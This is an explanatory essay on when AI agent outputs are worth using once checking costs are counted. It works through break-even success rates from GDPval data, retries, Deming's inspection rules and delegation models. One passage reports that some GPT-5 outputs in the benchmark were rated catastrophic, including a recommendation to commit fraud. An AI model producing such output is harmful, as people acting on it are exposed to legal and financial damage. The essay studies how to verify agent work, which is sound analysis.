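# The expected value of AI agent output when rare large wins come mixed with frequent costly errors

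## What makes an agent's output worth having?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps and returns a result. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, prepare reports and work on mathematical proofs. A few results are worth far more than they cost to produce, many are slightly useful, and many are wrong, sometimes in ways that take a person hours to discover. Whether an agent is worth using depends on its expected value, which is the average value of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This average is easy to calculate, but the probabilities and values that go into it are harder to obtain.

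### What an agent hands back

A user gives an agent a goal in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers connect the agent's underlying AI model to tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, which the agent uses to plan, act and pursue the goal with much less human help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to work "with little to no human oversight". For whoever is paying, most of the judging therefore comes at the end, when somebody has to inspect the finished work or take it on trust. An output is one piece of that finished work, such as a code change, a report or a proof.

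Software offers the fullest records of what agents produce. The usual output there is a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before someone merges it into the project. GitHub, a site where many programmers keep and share their code, is a common place to open one. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, each request has a page showing the changed lines, a description and the results of automated tests. During code review, other people read the change there, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections. The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, then merges the request or turns it down.

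GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, fits into the same routine. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a user assigns it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it works in a temporary computing environment where it can read the code, edit it and run tests. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and the agent can open only one pull request per task. It then requests a review, and GitHub tells users to review the work thoroughly before merging it. If the project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked for the pull request doesn't count, so at least one colleague also has to spend time on it.

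*GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents start 40% of pull requests on GitHub. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share rose from 17% in March 2026 to above 40% in September, when agents wrote the first draft of 110 million requests. EconoTimes points out that these figures count activity and don't measure whether the software was good or useful. The measures that GitHub offers to organisations using its agent have the same limit. They cover how many pull requests the agent created, how many of those people merged, and how long merging took. A merge is evidence that someone accepted a change, but the change may still be wrong, and a correct change may be worth ten dollars or ten thousand.

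### Success rate and value

People most often quote an agent's success rate, the share of its outputs that are acceptable, but they cannot tell from that figure whether the agent is useful. Suppose, for example, that a firm collects 100 outputs from an agent, as follows.

| Kind of output | Number | Result of using one | Result of using all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large win | 2 | +$50,000 | +$100,000 |
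| Ordinary success | 38 | +$200 | +$7,600 |
| Wrong | 60 | −$2,000 | −$120,000 |

Nobody at the firm can tell the three kinds apart at a glance. Checking one output costs $150.

If the firm uses every output unchecked, it gains $107,600 from the good ones and loses $120,000 on the wrong ones, for a net loss of $12,400. Replacing the counts with probabilities gives the expected value of a single unchecked output: 0.02 × $50,000 + 0.38 × $200 − 0.60 × $2,000 = −$124.

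If the firm instead checks all 100 outputs, and the check passes every good output and stops every wrong one, it keeps the $107,600, avoids the $120,000, and pays 100 × $150 = $15,000 for the checking. It gains $92,600. The agent and its 40% success rate are the same in both cases, so the difference between a loss and a large profit comes entirely from people checking the outputs.

The $150 is a verification cost, meaning the time and money spent judging whether a finished output is good enough to use. Oversight cost also includes the time spent instructing the agent, supervising it and correcting its work. The example leaves out this extra time and the price of running the agent, so both sums somewhat overstate the agent's value.

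Two variations show the difference between success rate and value more clearly. In the first, the two large wins become ordinary successes and nothing else changes. In the second, a different agent is right 90 times out of 100 but never produces anything worth more than $200. Errors and checks cost the same as before.

| Agent | Success rate | No checking | Perfect checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
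| 2 large wins, 38 ordinary successes | 40% | −$12,400 | +$92,600 |
| 40 ordinary successes | 40% | −$112,000 | −$7,000 |
| 90 ordinary successes | 90% | −$2,000 | +$3,000 |

The first two agents have the same success rate, but even with perfect checking, one makes money and the other loses it. The third is right more than twice as often as the first but earns about a thirtieth as much once the firm checks its work. Ranking the three by success rate would put the third agent, at 90%, on top. Without checking, it is the best of the three because it loses the least, but using none of them would be better.

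These numbers are made up, so they aren't evidence of whether real agents resemble the first row, but they show what a buyer would have to find out about a real agent.

### The quantities that decide the matter

The worth of an agent's output depends partly on how value is spread across the outputs. In the example, two outputs out of 100 carry 93% of the value. A distribution in which a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total is called heavy-tailed (statisticians use stricter definitions, based on how slowly the probability of extreme cases falls). The average of a few outputs is a poor guide to such a distribution, because most small samples would contain neither of the large wins and would make the agent look worthless. Harm can also be heavy-tailed. The example simplifies by giving every error the same cost, $2,000, but one wrong code change may waste an afternoon while another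 exposes customers' data.

The effect of an agent's error rate depends on what each error costs. If each wrong output in the example cost $20 instead of $2,000, the firm would gain $106,400 by using everything unchecked. Perfect checking would still bring in $92,600, which is $13,800 less. An agent that drafts possible titles for a talk can be wrong most of the time without doing damage, since the speaker ignores the bad ones. An agent that issues refunds could lose a company money at the same error rate.

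The loss from an error also depends on who bears it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. The worker and the employer each have their own benefit from success and loss from failure. When these differ, a worker who reasons correctly can still hand over the task with little checking when that is bad for the employer. The running example counts benefits and losses from the firm's side.

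The value of an agent's output also depends on the cost of checking it, which varies enormously between kinds of work. MIT Sloan observes that the use of AI has so far clustered where people can check outputs quickly, as with summaries, images and code, and that longer and riskier tasks will be harder to check. A program that sorts a list is quick to test, but a forecast for ten years from now takes far longer to check, even if the agent wrote it quickly. In *Agentics*, Clifford, co-founder of the AI company Nori, advises developers to delegate freely when code is hard to write and easy to verify. When both are hard, he sees a temptation to keep running the agent like a slot machine, hoping that one attempt comes out right. This is a practitioner's opinion, but repeated attempts do add to the cost of checking, because each one needs its own check. At $150 per check, ten attempts cost $1,500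 to judge, even if the agent charged little to make them.

The remaining quantity is how well the check sorts good outputs from bad. Real checks sometimes pass a wrong output, which then goes into use (a missed error), and sometimes reject a good one (a false rejection). A check's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it catches.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured both failures in simulated customer service for a retailer, where agents handled returns, exchanges, order changes and similar tasks. After an agent finished, the same AI model that had done the work read the last few messages of the conversation and accepted or rejected the result. A separate scoring program, which the agent could not see, determined whether the task had succeeded. The check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and it cost less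 than a cent per conversation. The share of all conversations that ended with a wrong result accepted as complete fell from 57% to 21%.

Whether that check is a good one depends on the other quantities. Zhang and colleagues compared it with giving the agent a written plan for the task, and found that the plan was worth more when an accepted error did little harm and the check was worth more when it did a lot. They also note a limit that the running example does not show. The check came after the agent had acted, so it could keep a task from being marked complete but could not reverse a refund or cancellation the agent had already made. Pull requests mostly avoid this problem, because a proposed change normally does not affect the finished product until somebody merges it.

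The two kinds of failure rarely cost the same. In the example, a missed error costs $2,000, rejecting an ordinary success costs $200, and rejecting a large win costs $50,000, as much as 25 missed errors. A false rejection rate of 17% could therefore eliminate very little of the agent's value or nearly all of it, depending on which outputs the check rejected. False rejections are also hard to notice, because nobody uses the rejected output and finds out that it was right.

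Missed errors can also cause no obvious problem at first. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a reviewer who merges an agent's change because the tests passed and the code looked clean. The guide cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found more redundant code and more technical debt per change in agents' work than in people's. Technical debt means shortcuts that work today but make later changes harder. A reviewer who checks only whether the code runs will miss these faults, and someone else will have to deal with them months later.

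### What would have happened without the agent

All the calculations so far compare using the agent with doing nothing, which is often the wrong comparison. Suppose the firm's own engineers would have produced the two $50,000 outputs anyway. The agent then saved them some hours but did not add $100,000. Its ordinary successes were worth $7,600 and checking cost $15,000, a loss of $7,400, so the firm comes out ahead only if the saved hours were worth more than $7,400.

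In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can always do the task by hand, so delegation has to beat that. When the AI system succeeds less often than the worker, handing over tasks without checking lowers the overall success rate. In one of their illustrations, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. If the worker checks the system's output and redoes the task whenever a check finds an error, the success rate rises, but the worker has to catch about 38% of the errors just to get back to 75%. Checking and redoing also take time. The break-even success rate, the share of acceptable outputs above which using the agent beats doing the work without it, therefore differs between tasks and between workers.

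In other cases, nobody would have done the work without the agent. GitHub promotes its agent as a way for teams to start tasks they would otherwise have skipped for lack of resources, including "nice to have" items that wait behind more urgent work. The full value of a good output is then a gain from using the agent, since the alternative was no output. That value may be small, though, because teams tend to leave undone the tasks they think matter less. A reviewer who spends an hour checking the agent's version also takes that hour from work the team had ranked higher.

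## How often must an agent succeed before using it saves time?

If someone would otherwise do a task by hand, an agent saves time only when its successes save more time than it takes to review all of its outputs, including the failures. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to calculate this for a broad range of office work. It compares AI models with experienced professionals and, in an appendix, estimates how long a task takes when a professional tries the model first.

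The GDPval benchmark tests AI models on a fixed set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The published results come from 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one example from the *GDPval* poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn notes and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to taking reservations. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, so they worked as agents.

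Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three professionals from the task's occupation grade each attempt. Each grader read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more finished versions without being told which one a person had made. The graders could sometimes guess the source anyway, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

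### One try, then do it by hand

Suppose a person gives a task to an agent, which takes M minutes, and then spends R minutes reviewing the output. With probability w the output is acceptable and the task is finished. Otherwise the person throws it away and does the whole task alone, which takes H minutes. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

Doing the task by hand from the start takes H. Subtracting one from the other, the agent saves wH − (M + R) minutes on average, which is more than zero only if

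w > (M + R) / H.

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. The person spends M + R on every task but saves H only when the agent succeeds, so the agent has to succeed often enough for the total time saved to exceed the total time spent.

In GDPval, professionals estimated that they took an average of 404 minutes per task, and other professionals in the field checked those estimates. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task. Ignoring the agent's own time, the break-even success rate is 109/404, or 27%. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, needed about four and a half minutes per task, and including that time raises the break-even rate to 28%. At median wages, doing a task by hand cost $361 and reviewing the agent's work cost $86, so the agent had to succeed about 24% of the time to reduce costs.

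Patwardhan and colleagues reported the results as speed ratios, where 2x means twice as fast as a professional working alone and anything below 1x is slower. The naive ratio is the professional's time divided by the model's (H/M), which doesn't account for review or failure.

| Model | Success rate | Naive ratio | Try once | Keep trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
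| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o produced its outputs 327 times faster than a professional, but a professional who tried it first would have taken about 15% longer than one who didn't use it. Trying GPT-5 first reduced the expected time by 44 minutes, to 360, of which 246 were spent redoing failed tasks and 109 reviewing outputs. Ranking the models by how much faster they were than a professional also puts them in exactly the wrong order, because the more capable models took longer to answer.

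The firm from the first section can run the same calculation in dollars. Suppose one of its engineers could do an ordinary task by hand for $200. If each check costs $150, the break-even success rate is 75%. An agent that is right 40% of the time loses the firm $70 per task, and one that is right 90% of the time saves it $30. Over 100 tasks, the first agent loses $7,000 and the second saves $3,000. These match the two agents' earlier totals with perfect checking, because each success is again worth $200. The calculation doesn't cover the two large wins if the engineers would never have produced them, because the break-even rate applies only to work that somebody was going to do anyway.

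### Trying again after a failure

A person whose first attempt fails can also run the agent again. Suppose they allow up to n tries and do the task by hand if all of them fail. The k-th try takes place only if the previous k − 1 failed, which has probability (1 − w)ᵏ⁻¹, and it costs M + R like the first. Adding up the tries gives a geometric series, and the expected time becomes

(M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿH.

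Subtracting this from H and collecting terms gives the expected saving:

[1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] × [H − (M + R)/w].

The first bracket is the chance that at least one try succeeds, which is positive whenever w is above zero. Whether the person gains or loses time therefore depends only on the second bracket, which is positive exactly when w > (M + R)/H. This condition doesn't include the number of tries, so the break-even success rate is the same for one try as for twenty. After a failure, the person faces the same choice as before, because the time already spent can't be recovered and another M + R minutes gives another chance w of saving H.

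Extra tries make the gain or loss bigger. With GPT-5's figures, the saving grows from 44 minutes with one try to 71 with two and 87 with three, and it approaches 113 with unlimited tries. With GPT-4o's, the loss grows from 60 minutes to 112 and then 158. The last column of the table above corresponds to unlimited tries.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failure doesn't change the odds of success on the next one. They probably aren't independent, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. Patwardhan and colleagues found that success rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours, fell steadily as tasks got longer, and differed a lot between occupations. An agent that has just failed is therefore more likely to be working on a task where its success rate is low.

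The size of this effect depends on how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. If that chance averages w and has variance V across tasks, then the probability of a failure followed by a success is w − w² − V. Dividing by the probability of the first failure, 1 − w, gives the chance that a second try succeeds after the first has failed:

w − V/(1 − w).

The person should run the agent a second time only if this exceeds (M + R)/H. A second try therefore requires an average success rate that is higher by V/(1 − w) than a first try requires.

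Suppose an agent succeeds 78% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 39%, the same as GPT-5's and above the break-even rate of 28%, so a first try is worth making. After a failure, though, there is an 82% chance that the task is one the agent can't do, and a second try succeeds only 14% of the time. The person should then stop and do the task by hand. Making the agent better at the half it can do wouldn't change this decision, because a failure would then be an even stronger sign that the task is in the other half. As long as the agent always fails on that half, a second try never has more than about a 17% chance of success.

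Patwardhan and colleagues mention an opposing effect. A person who has seen a bad output can change the instructions, which should improve the next try, and reviewing a second version of a familiar task should take less time. They conclude that their figures for repeated tries understate how much the models help. That would be right if failures were independent to begin with, but their ratios use average success rates, which don't measure how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger presumably depends on whether the first failure came from unclear instructions or from a task beyond the agent's ability.

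### What counts as a failure

Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's version to the professional's. This standard is demanding because ties count as failures, as do usable outputs that are slightly worse than the professional's. They also assume that every failure leads to a complete redo.

To assess how bad the failures were, other experts rated GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the professional's version. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's version. The most common rating, at a little under half, was acceptable but weaker than the professional's version.

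So fewer than a third of the losing outputs were unfit for use. Even if GPT-5 lost all of the 61% of comparisons it did not win, only about 18% of its outputs would have been unusable. Someone who accepted any usable output would then succeed 82% of the time, and the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to 185. The speedup for the same model on the same tasks would rise from 1.12x to about 2.2x, though some of the accepted work would be of lower quality.

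The assumption that a failed task must be redone from scratch matters at least as much. Suppose repairing a failed output takes a fraction f of the time needed to do the task from scratch. The expected time is then M + R + (1 − w)fH. With GPT-5's timings and f at 75%, the break-even success rate drops from 28% to 4%. If f is below about 72%, the agent saves time even if it never succeeds, because starting from its drafts saves more time than M + R. A failed output can also slow the work down, for example when the person has to undo changes or follows a wrong lead. If f is 110%, the break-even rate rises to 35%.

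### The review and the rest of the work

The 109 minutes of review time are a rough substitute for what a person would spend at work. Graders had to read an unfamiliar request and more than one version, whereas someone checking an output for their own job already knows the task and reads only one. This suggests that 109 minutes is too long. But the graders also had a professional's version to compare with, which makes it easier to notice what is missing, so a careful review without one could take longer. If a review took half as long, the break-even rate would be 15%, and if it took twice as long, 55%. GPT-5 stops saving time once a review takes more than about 153 minutes.

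The calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. In GDPval, two experts comparing the same versions agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy, but it also makes it likely that reviewers miss some errors and reject some acceptable work.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very large in some fields. A rough calculation shows how large that cost would have to be to cancel the savings from using a model. Trying GPT-5 once saved an average of $54 per task. If 3% of its failures were catastrophic, a little under 2% of all its outputs would be. If reviewers caught nine out of ten of these, somebody would still use a catastrophic output in about one task in 550. The whole saving would then disappear if each of those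 outputs cost $30,000 on average. A wrong diagnosis may cost more than that, though a badly formatted slide deck seems likely to cost far less.

Other simplifications make the agent look worse. Patwardhan and colleagues count the time spent reviewing the model's output but assume that a professional's own work needs no review, though they note that the professional or a supervisor would commonly check it. If that check also took 109 minutes, doing the task by hand would take 513 minutes, and the break-even success rate would fall from 28% to 22%. They also ignore the chance that the professional's work is bad, and they add the agent's running time to the professional's time, although the professional can usually do something else while waiting.

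The formula counts the time spent checking an agent's output but leaves out other oversight, such as writing the instructions. GDPval's requests come with the full context of the task, which somebody had to put together. If preparing a request took thirty minutes, the break-even rate would rise to 35% or 36%. Providing less context would save time, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data.

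Finally, the published ratios multiply the average failure rate by the average time of a task. This overstates the time saved if the agent fails more often on long tasks, as the models in GDPval did. For example, if one task takes 2 hours by hand and another takes 11.5 hours, and the agent's success rates are 58% and 20%, the average time is 405 minutes and the average success rate is 39%, almost exactly GPT-5's figures. The formula then gives a saving of about 44 minutes per task. But most of the failures fall on the long task, and calculating the two tasks separately shows that the person loses an average of about 10 minutes per task by trying the agent first.

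A person who knows this can avoid some of the loss by comparing w with (M + R)/H for each kind of task and using the agent only where it passes. The averages are a poor guide for that. In the 220 tasks, the time needed by hand ranged from half an hour to 100 hours, with a median of 5 hours and a mean of 9.49. (That mean is higher than the 404 minutes used for the speed ratios. With 9.49 hours and the same review time, the break-even success rate would be about 20%.)

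### Newer agents

The success rates in the table are out of date. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with professionals in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT‑5.2, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% for GPT‑5.4. In April 2026, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

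OpenAI did not publish new speed ratios with these scores, but the formula gives an estimate if the 2025 figures of 404 minutes for the work and 109 minutes for review still hold. The newer models' time per task is less certain. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, which would mean up to about 37 minutes per task. The table below shows results for both GPT-5's 4.5 minutes and 37 minutes.

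| Model | Wins or ties | Try once, agent takes 4.5 minutes | Try once, agent takes 37 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.2x | 1.9x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3x | 2.0x |

All five scores are far above the break-even success rate, even though that rate rises to 36% when the agent takes 37 minutes. The comparison with the 2025 table isn't quite fair, because these scores count ties as successes and the earlier ones didn't. Counting ties makes more sense here, since work as good as a professional's is presumably acceptable. Counting only outright wins would lower the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* describes a chart that puts GPT-5.4's outright win rate at about 71%, which would reduce its ratio from 2.2x to 1.7x. However, the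 figure given for ties can't be right, so the 71% may be wrong too.

The larger uncertainty is the review time. Nobody has shown that a professional needs the same 109 minutes to check GPT-5.5's work as to check GPT-5's. If it does take that long, review takes up 109 of the 175 minutes that a task requires with GPT-5.5, compared with 109 of 360 with GPT-5. Even an agent that never failed would give a speedup of only 3.6x if people kept reviewing all its work. Cutting the 109 minutes by a quarter would save more time than raising GPT-5.5's success rate from 85% to 90%.

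OpenAI's announcements give no comparable score for later models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2, an adapted version of the benchmark. These ratings rank models against one another and don't measure how often a model matches a professional. The results for professional work in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* do not include GDPval. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the adapted version. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 against 45.

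*The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) found that business customers' use of OpenAI's strongest models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. That is weak, and with so few departments it could easily be chance. Even if the correlation is real, people may use a model more without saving any time.

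We shouldn't expect success rates as high as GPT-5.5's on harder work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, on which the best model scored 12% at the start of November. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). A GDPx score isn't necessarily the share of outputs that somebody could use, so we can't simply substitute it for w. But if an agent did succeed on 12% of such tasks, trying it first would save time only if a person could review the output in less than 12% of the time the task takes by hand, which is 4.8 hours for a 40-hour task.

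## How much checking is worth its cost?

The break-even success rate applies when somebody reviews every output in full. People can also check quickly, check only some outputs, or not check at all. The best choice depends mainly on how often the agent is wrong, how much a wrong output costs when somebody uses it, how much a check costs, and how well it catches errors.

### The value of a check

Let p be the share of outputs that are good, V their average value, and L the loss when somebody uses a wrong one. Using everything unchecked gives an expected value of pV − (1 − p)L per output. Now suppose a check costs c, has a detection rate of d, and turns away a share f of the good outputs. The expected value becomes

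p(1 − f)V − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c.

Subtracting the unchecked value shows that checking is better than using everything unchecked when

(1 − p)dL − pfV > c.

The left-hand side is the loss that the check prevents, minus the good work it throws away.

In the running example, p is 0.4, L is $2,000 and the good outputs are worth $2,690 on average. A check that catches 80% of the errors and rejects nothing good costs $150 per output and prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $960. Over 100 outputs, the firm keeps $107,600 from the 40 good ones, loses $24,000 on the 12 errors that get through and pays $15,000 for checking, which leaves $68,600. A perfect check at the same price would leave $92,600, and with no check the firm would lose $12,400. A check with the 61% detection rate and 17% false rejection rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in customer service would leave about $27,500.

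The firm can use the same condition to decide how thorough its checks should be. In this example, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $12 per output. Suppose a more careful review costs $400 and catches 95% of errors instead of 80%. It prevents another $180 of losses per output but costs another $250, so the firm should stay with the $150 check. If the agent were wrong only 10% of the time, an extra point of detection would be worth only $2, which would justify even less thorough checking.

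The condition compares checking only with using every output unchecked, but the firm can also use none of them, so passing the condition doesn't mean that the firm should use the agent. In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which knowing something raises the expected value of the best available decision. Without a check, the firm's best decision is to discard the outputs and get zero, since using them loses an average of $124 each. With the 80% check, it gets an average of $836 per output before paying for the check. The firm should therefore pay at most $836 per output for the check, rather than the $960 difference between checking and using everything unchecked.

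The difference matters for the agent with 40 ordinary successes and no large wins, which lost the firm money even with perfect checking. A perfect check prevents $1,200 of losses per output, eight times its $150 cost, but it is worth only $80 because the good outputs add no more than that on average. A check is worth nothing if the decision is already fixed, for example if the firm will send a report tonight whatever the reviewer finds.

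### Everything or nothing

Factories faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) considers a manufacturer that receives parts from a supplier. His rule is to inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of taking apart and repairing a product that contains a defective one, and to inspect none if it is lower.

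If the check makes no mistakes (d = 1 and f = 0), the condition above reduces to the rule that checking pays when the error rate, 1 − p, exceeds c/L. For the firm, this threshold is $150/$2,000, or 7.5%. If the check catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 9.4%, because the firm spends the same amount on checking but catches fewer errors. If the check also rejects 10% of good outputs, the threshold rises further, to 10.5% when a good output is worth $200 and about 22% when it is worth $2,690.

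The firm's original agent is wrong 60% of the time, so the firm should check all its work under any of these assumptions. The decision is closer for the agent that is right 90% of the time, because its 10% error rate falls between the break-even rates of 9.4% and 10.5%. A few false rejections are enough to make checking its work cost more than it saves.

Deming's rule is to check either every part or none, because they all look the same to the inspector. Each check has the same expected gain, so if checking half the parts is worthwhile, checking the other half is too.

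SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes two of Deming's examples. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit, and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The actual rate was 15 in 100,000, and the company was wasting almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. In the other example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking was worthwhile if more than one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should have checked them all.

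The rule requires a steady error rate. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) describes a process as in statistical control when its results vary only at random, with no sign of a special cause such as a badly set machine. A manufacturer can then use past results to predict the quality of tomorrow's output. An agent's error rate can change when the developer updates the model, or when users write different instructions or give it a new kind of task, so last month's error rate may be a poor predictor of this month's.

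For this reason, Deming warns against skipping inspection out of ignorance. A manufacturer needs records showing that the defect rate is safely below the threshold, and it should keep testing small samples to check that it stays there. For an agent, these samples may have to be fairly large. If the error rate had risen to 10%, a sample of five outputs would still all pass 59% of the time. A sample of 30 would all pass only about 4% of the time, but checking it would cost $4,500.

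Papadakis, who supervised quality and inspection work in manufacturing, analysed several cases where Deming's criterion called for full inspection and found that the inspection had saved money. The aim was to improve production until inspection could stop. In several of the cases, production did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

Deming also assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail a test before it leaves the factory, so a missed defect costs the manufacturer a known repair bill. This assumption fits agents less well, because an agent's mistake may reach a customer or stay hidden for a year. If the firm thinks an error costs $2,000 when the true average is $20,000, it will use a threshold of 7.5% instead of the correct 0.75%.

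### Checking some outputs and not others

Inspectors can also use a sample to decide what to do with a particular batch, but only if quality varies from batch to batch. When a process is in statistical control, each item has the same known chance of being defective whatever the sample contains, so the sample provides no information about the rest of the batch. When quality varies unpredictably between batches, a bad sample suggests that the rest of the batch is bad too.

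For that situation, Deming recommends rules devised by Joyce Orsini. They call for inspecting everything if a defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, they call for testing 200 items and accepting the rest of the batch only if none of the 200 is defective. The running example has a ratio of about 13, so the 200-item test would apply, but it would suit the firm poorly. The firm has only 100 outputs, and even with thousands it would nearly always end up checking all of them. An agent that was wrong just 1% of the time would fail the test in 87% of batches, even though that error rate is far below the firm's 7.5% threshold. The test covers such a wide range of cost ratios that it can't be right for all of them.

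When the defect rate is close to the threshold, inspecting everything costs about the same as inspecting nothing. Deming would then inspect everything because that provides information faster. This makes sense for a new agent too, because the first hundred checks show how often it fails and on what tasks, which can make later decisions easier.

The larger savings probably come from finding out which outputs are risky. When the agent gets 90 of 100 outputs right, the firm makes $3,000 if it checks every output perfectly. Suppose it notices that 60 of the outputs are routine changes, of which one is wrong, and that the other 40 touch unfamiliar code, of which nine are wrong. The error rate is under 2% for the routine changes and over 22% for the rest, so with a threshold of 7.5%, the firm should check only the 40. It then pays $6,000 for checking instead of $15,000, loses $2,000 on the error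 it misses, and makes $10,000.

Knowing which group an output belongs to is therefore worth $7,000 per 100 outputs, or $70 each, so sorting is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The same reasoning applies when errors are equally common but some cost more. With a $150 check, the threshold is 75% for outputs where an error costs $200 and 0.75% where it costs $20,000.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a customer who first gets a cheap, unreliable signal of the output's quality, then decides whether to pay for a better one. The cheap signal might be the length of an answer or the result of a small set of tests, and the better one a human judgement or a larger set of tests. In their experiments with question answering and code generation, deciding on the second check after seeing the result of the first worked better than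 fixing the checks in advance.

### When the worker decides how hard to check

So far, we have assumed that the firm pays for the checks, bears the losses and decides how much to check. In most workplaces, an employee decides how much to check, and Huang and colleagues model that choice in detail.

The worker hands the task to an AI system with probability x and, if they do, puts effort s into checking the result. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The worker alone succeeds with probability p_w and the AI system with probability p_a. Effort s catches a share φ(s) of the system's errors, and the worker then redoes those tasks by hand. The overall chance of success is

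(1 − x)p_w + x[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The terms stand for the three ways a task can end well: the worker does it properly, the AI system does it properly, or the system fails and the worker notices and then gets it right. The cost has a matching form. If C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI system and C_v(s) the cost of checking, the total is

(1 − x)C_w + x[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w].

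The worker gains b from a success, loses ℓ from a failure and bears the cost of their own effort. The institution bears only a fraction of that cost, and it has its own gain and loss, which are usually larger than the worker's.

Huang and colleagues assume that checking has diminishing returns. A quick look finds the obvious mistakes, but finding the rest may require redoing a calculation or asking an expert. In their main illustration, the share of errors caught is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is effort as a fraction of the maximum and α is the worker's ability to check. When α = 1, a quarter of the maximum effort catches 33% of errors, half catches 50%, and full effort catches 67%.

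At any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in x. The worker should therefore delegate always or never, for the same reason that Deming's manufacturer inspects all the parts or none. The remaining options are to work by hand, delegate with checks, or delegate without them. A small change in abilities can move the worker from one option to another.

Some of these switches are abrupt. With the default parameters, doing a task by hand costs the worker 5(1 − β), where β is their efficiency. A poor checker, with an ability of 0.1, works by hand if β is above 0.72 and delegates without checking if it is below. The worker is indifferent between the two at 0.72, but the institution loses about 2.2 units at this switch because the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

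Better checking ability can also lead a worker to delegate when this harms the institution. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 works by hand until their checking ability reaches about 0.35, then switches to delegating and goes from no checking to about three quarters of full effort. They catch only about 35% of the errors, and the institution is 0.2 units worse off than before. The institution gains from the switch only once the worker's checking ability passes about 0.39.

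### One worker in numbers

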